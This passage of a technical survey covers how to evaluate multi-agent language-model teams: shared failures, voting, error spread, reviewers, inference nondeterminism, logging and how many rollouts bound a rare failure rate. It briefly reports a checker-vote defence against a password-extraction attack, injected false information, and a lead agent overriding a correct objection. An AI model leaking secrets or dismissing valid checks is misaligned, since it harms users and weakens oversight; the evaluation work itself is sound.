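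*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that models can all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, which gives the observed rate a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also gave models the same science questions in two formats. The models all failed on 10 of 79 questions when they had to write their own answers, but on almost none when the answers were multiple-choice. Agents that write database commands are closer to the written-answer format.

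Some published reliability figures do not account for errors that models share. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a product in which several models vote on each step of a task. They calculate that if each model errs 5% of the time, a vote of 5 models reduces the error rate to 0.11%, and a vote of 13 reduces it to 3.4 per million. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across calls with different random seeds. If 5% of each model's errors were shared by all the models, the error rate could not fall below 0.25%, or 2,500 per million, however many models voted.

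### Voting and its limits

A vote adds a component of its own, the software that counts the votes. If it fails with probability $v$, and the agents produce a wrong majority with probability $\Phi$, then Tunctürk and colleagues give the system's failure rate as

$$v + (1-v)\,\Phi.$$

The system's failure rate can never be lower than $v$, the failure rate of the vote-counting software. Three independent agents that each fail in 1 of 1,000 rollouts produce a wrong majority in only about 3 of every million. But if the vote-counting software fails once in 10,000 rollouts, those failures alone reach the company's limit of 1 in 10,000.

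Tunctürk and colleagues tested a majority vote of three models that read hazard codes from web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with several codes, the best model failed in 0 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It kept 36 of the 37 individual failures out of the final answer, but deploying the best model alone would have worked no worse. The middle model's failures all came from one chemical, and the weakest model's came from three others. With only seven chemicals, there was a better than even chance that the two models would fail on different ones by luck.

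The one failed vote happened because a server error lost a model's answer. The rule then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a code. Amar's supply-chain experiment had a similar problem because the software recorded failed calls as decisions to order nothing. The database company should log lost calls separately from the agents' decisions. It should still count any deletions caused by lost calls if the deployed system handles those calls in the same way, because the data would be gone either way.

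### Errors that spread

The agents in a vote work in parallel, but in the database team the planner's output becomes the workers' input, so a mistake by the planner can affect all the workers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a retrieval error can stay local if the coordinator compares the workers' results with independent evidence, or spread if the coordinator sends the same false premise to all of them.

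Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the effect of false information by running a team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with the false information injected. They tested six ways of organising a team, with three models, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. When the false information went into the input that all agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the worst case for one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents communicated in a mesh.

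They also tested whether an evaluator could predict a team's response from measurements of individual agents. For each agent, they fitted a matrix that relates errors in its input to errors in its output, then combined the matrices in the order in which the agents ran. The predictions ranked the conditions well, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 against the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a direct fit from the injected error to the final output. The predicted sizes were less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues state that their scores measure responses to injected errors, not the probability of failing a task. The method could help the company decide which agent to repair, but it can't show whether deletions happen once in 10,000 rollouts.

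### When checking dampens errors

So far, interaction has mostly looked harmful, but there is a good case that it can help, since people often add agents so that one can catch another's mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, designs in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while agents that worked separately had 4.6% more. However, teams with a coordinator didn't complete more tasks than single agents, succeeding on 46.3% on average compared with 46.6%.

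The same study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and coordinated agents 4.4-fold. These numbers come from an analysis of the execution logs and are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so a 17-fold increase in the failure rate would be impossible. Separate agents failed on 63%, which is 1.2 times as often.

A chain of agents can also reduce unsupported claims in a text as it passes along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

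Watts and Sokol make the strongest case for checking in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their system, several checkers vote on each draft, and the model writes a new one if too few approve. In one test, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 replies to a particular attack. With six checkers and a threshold of four approvals, it revealed the password in 3.2% of 1,000 accepted replies, between the 2.2% and 4.2% that the paper's two formulas had predicted. In a second test, on a mathematics problem where the user insists on a wrong answer, the failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.

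Watts and Sokol prove that with a good choice of the number of checkers and the threshold, the failure rate falls exponentially with cost, as long as some safe draft has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. From this they project failure rates of one in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the original cost. It is hard to put much weight on these projections because the estimates use samples of only 50 to 100 drafts. An unsafe draft that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would be missing from a sample of 100 nine times in ten, and if the checkers tend to approve it, adding more of them makes it more likely to get through. Watts and Sokol say that nobody can fully guarantee the condition on approval rates when the number of possible drafts is so large.

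Suppose the planner and the two workers in the database team each introduce a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, or about 3 in 1,000 altogether. To bring the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, the reviewer must catch about 97% of these errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses such a central checker, assuming that the workers' errors are independent and that the checker's detection rate is roughly constant. A real reviewer's detection rate probably varies. It will be lower if the reviewer reads only the planner's summary, or if it runs on the same model as the workers and makes the same mistakes.

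The reviewer also has to be able to stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated security incident in which one agent correctly identified the compromised machine and objected that the lead agent had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change its decision. Checking worked better where the procedure required a sign-off before a release could go ahead. In the database team, a reviewer who reads the log after the deletion can't prevent it, so the software should hold each destructive command until the reviewer approves it.

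*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs and found that failures to correct errors or reach a sound agreement were more common than isolated first mistakes. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often correction succeeds, but the finding suggests that evaluators should test the correction step as carefully as the agents that do the work.

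### When component rates may be multiplied

The probability that at least one of four agents fails is at most the sum of their individual failure rates, even if their failures are dependent. That sum is also an upper limit on the team's failure rate if the evaluator measured each agent on the kind of input it receives inside the team and if every team failure includes a failure by some agent. The second condition may not hold, because a team can fail even when each agent carries out its own step correctly. For example, one agent might copy a table to a new location while another deletes the original before the copy is complete. No test of a single agent would reveal this problem.

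Multiplication needs more care. The probability of a chain of events is always a product, but of conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(A, B, C) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B \mid A)\,\Pr(C \mid A, B).$$

Suppose the planner names the wrong database in 1 of 1,000 rollouts ($A$), the workers carry out the instruction half the time ($B$), and a failure occurs only if the reviewer also misses the error ($C$). If the reviewer missed 2% of errors in a separate test, multiplying the three rates gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, below the 1 in 10,000 the company will accept. But in practice, the errors that reach the reviewer come with a plan that makes them look reasonable. If the reviewer misses 40% of those, the true failure rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the company's limit.

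Multiplying separately measured rates is therefore reasonable only when the components fail for unrelated reasons and the later ones receive the same cases in the test as in the team. A permission setting that blocks deletion commands may come close to meeting these conditions, because it works the same way however persuasive the plan is. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a data source, or that read one another's messages, don't meet them. For those agents, the evaluator needs rollouts of the whole team, or at least of everything downstream of the error.

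The company could, for example, plant a wrong database name in the planner's instructions, run the rest of the team 200 times, and multiply the share of runs that end in a deletion by how often the planner makes that mistake in ordinary rollouts. The result is the part of the failure rate due to this mistake, as long as the planted instructions resemble the planner's real ones.

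## Controlling and recording randomness when inference is nondeterministic

Some of the variation between rollouts of the same request is deliberate, and some comes from the servers and tools around the models. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, classify it by the layer at which it enters. Four sources matter most for a test campaign:

| Source of variation | Example in the database team | What the evaluator can do |
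|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The planner writes "remove" in one run and "archive" in another | Seed the random draws, or log the text |
| Numerical differences in the server | Other customers' requests change how a worker's token probabilities round | Use batch-invariant software, or log the text |
| Order and timing of messages and tool replies | One worker's query times out, so the other worker acts first | Log replies and their order of arrival |
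| Silent changes to the model or configuration | The provider updates the reviewer's model overnight | Pin versions and rerun control scenarios |

A seed, the number that sets the starting point of a random number generator, controls only token sampling. It can't keep a database row from changing, prevent a timeout, or remove the numerical differences that can make a model's answers vary even at temperature 0.

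### From a rounding error to a different action

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the small numbers first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

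A language model's token probabilities come from a very large number of such sums, computed on graphics processors (GPUs). To use a GPU efficiently, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The GPU's low-level routines, called kernels, divide up the sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four numbers to add and two processor cores. When a request is alone in its batch, each core adds two of the numbers, and the result is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When the batch has four requests, each core handles whole requests, and the result is $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

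When Horace He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that nondeterminism comes from parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order and adding their results in that order. A server also returns the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. But no customer controls what the others send, so the batch size is effectively random for each of them.

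These tiny differences usually don't change which token the model picks, because the most probable token is well ahead of the runner-up, but near-ties do occur. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so at temperature 0 it wrote a different word.

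Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how common near-ties are. They define the margin as the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. At about 1% of positions the margin was below 0.1, which means that the top token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Moving to a different type of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063 in BF16, the 16-bit number format that most servers use. For small margins, the chance that a margin is below $x$ was roughly $0.1x$. Only half of the shifts go in the direction that favours the runner-up, so the chance of a flip at any one token is about

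$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003.$$

At a flip rate of 0.003 per token, the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is $1-(1-0.003)^{1{,}000}$, or about 95%. A fuller version of this calculation typically predicted 1.5 times as much divergence as Cooper and colleagues observed. The flip rate is proportional to the size of the shift, so increasing precision tenfold makes flips ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

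A single differing token can change the rest of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. The agent then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. Its next command searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. The single-file search led to a patch in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the directory search led to a correct fix. In a multi-agent system, the altered text would also go to other agents as their instructions.

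Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) found that batch effects noticeably shift token probabilities that lie between 0.1 and 0.9 but barely change those near 0 or 1. A random draw near the boundary between two tokens can therefore select a different token, even with the same seed. The shifts also introduce small errors into the logged token probabilities that importance sampling relies on.

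### How much the results vary

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

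This is harmless, but it shows that a supposedly deterministic system can have a rare branch. An evaluator who sent the prompt three times would have had a 98% chance of seeing only "Queens". The rate of 8 in 1,000 also depends on how the requests were batched, as well as on the model.

Yuan and colleagues instead varied the hardware and batch size. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. With so few problems, each one moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some token, so most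 changes in the text evidently didn't affect whether the answer was right.

They also warn that evaluations with random sampling may need substantially more runs in BF16, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 16 runs per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied across configurations with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Ordinary sampling alone could produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64, so rounding may not have added any variation. As with interaction between agents, rounding increases the number of rollouts an evaluator needs only if it changes $p$ itself or makes rollouts under the same server conditions fail together.

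In the largest study of agents, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. They tested three models with two sets of agent software, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature, and ran the whole benchmark ten times in each of the 12 conditions. Within a condition, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not reduce this spread in any condition and only delayed the point at which runs diverged. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 with normal sampling and at token 56 at temperature 0.

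Setting the temperature to 0 also changed how well some agents performed. With the same agent software, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent results may therefore be measuring a different system from the one that will be deployed.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs from the size of the improvement that the evaluator wants to detect. For a true improvement $\delta$ and a run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard formula for a comparison at the 5% significance level with 80% power is

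$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With their median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, matching their recommendations. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 rollouts. These run counts suit comparisons of average success, but the database company cares about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of a percentage point.

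### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fixed order makes the server slower, because it can no longer divide the work most efficiently for each batch. In a separate speed test with a small model, Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 with batch-invariant ones and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source server, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

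The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. If GPU time made up the whole $2 price of a database rollout, a 74% reduction would raise the price to about $7.70, and the same budget would buy about a quarter as many rollouts. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further problem on shared servers, where a single request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slower kernels. In its example, this reduced the server's output by 56%.

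Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, is a faster alternative to batch-invariant kernels. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. The server can keep using ordinary kernels because most of them give a request the same result at any position in a batch, provided the batch size doesn't change. One step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

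These guarantees apply only to one type of GPU and one version of the software. Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature 0 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores a model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, reduced this to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on all three GPUs. These kernels removed the differences in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, one problem still diverged because of a component they had not replaced.

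The database company can install such kernels only if it runs the models itself. Even with a deterministic model server, the order of messages and the timing of tool replies can still vary.

### Which randomness belongs in the failure rate

The failure rate should average over everything that will vary in deployment. If the company's agents will sample tokens at temperature 1 on a busy shared server, the test should use the same temperature and a similarly busy server, and it should include timeouts. Removing that randomness would make the results easier to reproduce, but they would apply to a different system from the one the company plans to deploy.

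*Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy at temperature 0 doesn't estimate its probability of a wrong answer under sampling, because two models can share the same most probable output and still have very different error probabilities. Suppose that, at one step of a clean-up task, a worker agent gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a token that begins a destructive command. With sampling, it will write that token once in 10,000 attempts on average. At temperature 0, it will almost never write it, so the test will miss the failure. If the probability were 51%, the agent would write the token about half the time with sampling and nearly every time at temperature 0.

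Now suppose that the deployed system really is deterministic, including its tools and message order. Each scenario then has a single outcome, so its failure probability $P$ is either 0 or 1. In the variance formula from the previous section, the part that comes from randomness within a scenario vanishes:

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}_{0} + \operatorname{Var}(P) = p(1-p).$$

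All the variation lies between scenarios, so repeating a scenario adds no information. Running 100 scenarios 100 times each would cost the company $20,000 and teach it no more than running each once for $200. It should instead run 10,000 different scenarios, including different wordings of similar requests, because deterministic committees of agents can still diverge when the wording of their task changes.

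Running a team deterministically in deployment doesn't make it safe either, because a request that makes the team delete production data once will do so every time somebody submits it.

Determinism helps in replaying a failure, finding its cause, and comparing two versions of a system under matched conditions. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using seeded runs as diagnostic controls for these purposes and measuring production behaviour as a distribution over many runs.

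### Seeds and logs

If the server supports it, the evaluator should give every model call its own random stream, for example by computing the seed from the rollout number, the agent's name and the turn number. If all four agents drew from one shared stream, one extra token from the planner would shift the random numbers that every later agent receives. With separate streams, the evaluator can change the planner's prompt and still give the reviewer the same random numbers as before.

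Seeds must differ between agents and between rollouts. Two workers with the same model, prompt and seed would write identical text, which would create a common-cause failure that doesn't exist in production. Reusing one seed for every repeat of a scenario would mostly reproduce the same rollout, and the evaluator would mistake the copies for independent evidence.

Support for seeds is uneven. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request and returns the same text for the same input and seed, even at temperatures above 0. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. It treats each model call as a random input that can't be regenerated, so it records the output. Recording works with any provider.

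A useful log contains the full text each model received, its reply, the action the software extracted from that reply, every tool call and its result, all retries and timeouts, and each message's arrival time and order. A log with only the final answer and a list of commands doesn't show where two rollouts diverged.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested how much such logs help. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks on web tasks, all at temperature 0. When they ran the same task again, the same failure came back 68% of the time. They then restarted the agents and fed them the recorded model and tool replies up to a chosen point, checking at each call that the request matched the log, and let everything after that point run live. The same failure then came back 81% of the time.

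If an engineer changes a prompt, reruns a failed task and no longer sees the failure, the change may have done nothing, since the original failure was absent from 32% of reruns without any change. A fairer test is to replay the log to just before the error, then run the changed and unchanged versions several times each. The engineer must also restore the external state, because replaying the conversation against a database where the table is already missing would make the agents behave differently.

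For rare failures, the log has to be complete from the start because reproducing a failure can be expensive. If a deletion occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts and each rollout costs $2, running rollouts until another deletion occurs costs $20,000 on average.

Recorded tool replies are less suitable for estimating the failure rate. An agent that issues a new command needs a reply that the log doesn't contain, and fixed replies remove the timeouts and changing data that may cause real failures. For rollouts that count toward the estimate, the evaluator should use a fresh copy of the test database each time and let the tools respond live.

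Some benchmarks also simulate time. *ContractBench* (2026) combines a virtual clock, seeded randomness, temperature 0 and fixed model versions. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% gave consistent results over three runs. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, including one that tested whether agents wait properly when a service limits their requests. Timing-sensitive tasks remained the hardest to reproduce, even with a simulated clock. Three matching runs also provide little evidence about a branch that appears in 1 rollout in 1,000.

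### Keeping the system the same throughout a campaign

Thousands of rollouts may take days or weeks, during which the system under test can change without anyone noticing. The evaluator should fix and record the exact version of each model, prompt, tool description and software library, and the type of GPU if known. Storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the fixed part of each prompt makes accidental changes easy to spot.

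Cooper and colleagues found that a date in the prompt had caused differences that looked like a hardware effect. The standard template for Llama 3.2, one of the models they used, inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of problems diverged between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed.

A provider of hosted models can change its servers, or even the model itself, without changing the model's name. The evaluator can check for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of control scenarios throughout the campaign. If the company runs its own deterministic server, any difference in a control's output means something has changed. On a hosted service, outputs vary even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator has to compare how often each outcome occurs.

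The controls need outcomes common enough to compare. An event with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear in them, but the red team's request with two nearly identical database names leads to a deletion in about 15% of rollouts. If the company runs it 200 times at each check, for $400, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points between two checks. Blocked deletions, the number of tool calls and the choice of first command can reveal smaller changes. Even if these checks pass, the rare failure rate may have changed, since an update could affect only a kind of request that the controls don't include. The evaluator should keep control rollouts out of the main count because they come from hand-picked scenarios.

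The campaign should cover the range of server loads that the deployed team will meet. Load affects batch sizes, and it also affects delays, which may matter more for a team of agents. Suppose the database team fails in 0.5 of 10,000 rollouts at night and in 2 of 10,000 during office hours, when timeouts make the workers repeat commands. If 80% of real requests arrive in office hours, the overall rate is

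$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.7$$

per 10,000. A test that runs only at night, when computing may be cheaper, would report less than a third of that. Running the scenarios in random order also prevents one type of request from always coinciding with the same time of day.

If a model does change halfway through, the evaluator can't simply combine the counts. With $n_1$ rollouts of the old version, which fails at rate $p_1$, and $n_2$ of the new version, which fails at rate $p_2$, the combined estimate has the expected value

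$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \frac{n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

Suppose the company runs 20,000 rollouts of a version that fails once in 100,000, and then the provider switches to one that fails 3 times in 10,000. After another 10,000 rollouts, the company should expect 0.2 failures from the old version and 3 from the new one. The pooled rate is about 1.07 per 10,000, close to the tolerated rate, but it averages the two versions with weights that depend only on when the provider switched. The new version will be in service, and at 50,000 rollouts a month it will cause about 15 deletions a month, while the pooled estimate predicts about 5.

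The failure counts alone may not reveal the change. If the rate had been constant, three failures would still all fall in the last third of the campaign by chance about 4% of the time, so this pattern suggests a change but is far from conclusive. The evaluator needs the version records and control scenarios to find the change. Only rollouts of the version that will go into service count towards its failure rate. Rollouts between the last check that matched and the first that didn't could belong to either version, so the company should leave them out too, unless a log records which model produced them.

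## How many rollouts bound a failure rate

The database company wants to know how many rollouts it must run to show that the team deletes data less than once in 10,000 rollouts. The numbers below assume that rollouts are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, repeats of one scenario tend to fail together and judges miss failures, so a real evaluation usually needs more rollouts.

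### When no rollout fails

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound after a clean test is the rate $p_U$ at which such a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate is above $p_U$, a clean result is rarer still, so the bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of evaluations. Setting $p_U$ to the tolerated rate and solving for $n$ gives

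$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 29{,}955.8.$$

The company therefore needs 29,956 rollouts without a single deletion, which cost about $60,000.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed for medicine in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. The 3 is for 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so the company would need about 23,000 or 46,000 clean rollouts, respectively.

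The company's first test, 1,000 clean rollouts, bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, thirty times the tolerated rate. Published safety tests are often about that size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, would bound the harm rate at 1 in 174. A clean run on the largest of the paper's eight test suites, which has 2,100 items, would bound it at 1 in 701.

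The number of agents does not affect this bound, just as it does not affect the variance of a single outcome. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) applies the same kind of bound to simulated robots, assuming that rollouts are independent and that the simulator matches reality exactly.

The count $n$ must include only rollouts that the claim covers. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested whether a checking program would accept defective work. The program accepted none of 209 defective samples, but an earlier version of the paper divided by all 271, including 62 sound samples that the program could not wrongly accept. The published bound rose from 1.4% to 1.8% after an outside reviewer noticed the error. In the database team's ordinary workload, 5% of requests are bulk clean-ups. A test of 29,956 rollouts with no failures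 would include about 1,500 clean-ups, so it would bound their failure rate at only 1 in 500.

### When some rollouts fail

If $k$ rollouts fail, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound, is the rate $p_U$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of evaluations. This happens only when the observed number of failures is so low that, at the true rate, the chance of seeing that many or fewer is less than 5%.

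For rare failures, the bound is approximately $c/n$, where $c$ is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Two failures in 30,000 rollouts, for example, give a bound of $6.30/30{,}000$, or 2.1 in 10,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 while allowing one failure, the company would need about 47,400 rollouts.

It may well want to allow some failures, because a plan that allows none rejects most teams that are only somewhat safer than the limit. A team that fails once in 20,000 rollouts is twice as safe as the company requires, but its chance of getting through 29,956 rollouts without a failure is

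$$(1-0.00005)^{29{,}956} \approx 0.22.$$

Every plan in this table passes a team at exactly the tolerated rate 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Rollouts | Cost | Passes at 1 in 20,000 | Passes at 1 in 40,000 | Passes at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | $60,000 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | $95,000 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | $126,000 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | $155,000 | 46% | 87% | 99% |
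| 10 | 169,600 | $339,000 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

Reliability engineers call the chance of passing a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans* notes that only an infinitely long test would remove both. In Minitab's *Example of Demonstration Test Plan*, a part with a characteristic lifetime four times the required one passes a zero-failure test only about 61% of the time. The example suggests using a larger sample or allowing more failures to improve those odds.

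An evaluator should therefore choose both the limit and a lower rate at which the system ought to pass. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends setting both error probabilities in advance and calculating $n$ from them. If the database team's failure rate is 1 in 20,000, the company needs about 194,000 rollouts, with up to 12 failures allowed, to give the team at least an 80% chance of passing. If the rate were 1 in 12,500, the same chance of passing would require about 1.4 million rollouts. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies robot controllers in simulation, warns that the number of rollouts needed grows rapidly as the rate approaches the limit.

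### Bounding a rate and estimating it

A bound is evidence that the failure rate is below a limit, but it isn't an estimate of the rate. After 29,956 rollouts without a failure, the true rate could be 1 in 20,000, 1 in a million or zero.

To estimate the rate, an evaluator needs enough failures to measure. The standard error of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error $r$, and solving for $n$ gives

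$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2} \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}.$$

At 1 in 10,000, the million rollouts mentioned earlier for a relative error of 10% fall to about 111,000 for 30%. At $2 a rollout:

| True rate or limit | Clean rollouts to bound it | Rollouts to estimate it to 30% | Rollouts to estimate it to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 ($600) | 1,100 ($2,200) | 9,900 ($19,800) |
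| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 ($6,000) | 11,100 ($22,200) | 100,000 ($200,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 ($60,000) | 111,000 ($222,000) | 1 million ($2 million) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 ($600,000) | 1.1 million ($2.2 million) | 10 million ($20 million) |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million ($6 million) | 11 million ($22 million) | 100 million ($200 million) |

The number of rollouts needed to show that a failure rate is below a limit depends on the limit, but estimating the rate takes a number that depends on the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. If the team fails once in a million rollouts, the company can show with about 30,000 rollouts that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but estimating it with a relative error of 30% would take about 11 million. For a relative error $r$, the expected number of failures needed is $np \approx 1/r^2$, so an error of 30% takes about 11 failures and 10% takes about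 100, whatever the rate.

Even 30% is rather loose, because it is only one standard error. Eleven failures in 111,000 rollouts give an exact two-sided 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000, so the company still wouldn't know whether the team meets its limit.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which people sometimes treat as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule gives only a worst case, and propose $2/(5n)$ as an estimate when nothing has failed. For 29,956 rollouts without a failure, their estimate is about 1 in 75,000, or 0.7 deletions a month, compared with 5 from the bound. The estimate is usable for planning, but the data don't determine it, since a test with no failures is also compatible with any lower rate.

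Using a cautious bound in a later calculation can make the result less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, so it gave a higher chance, 5.3%.

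### Why the textbook interval fails

The interval in most introductory courses treats $\hat p$ as normally distributed and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

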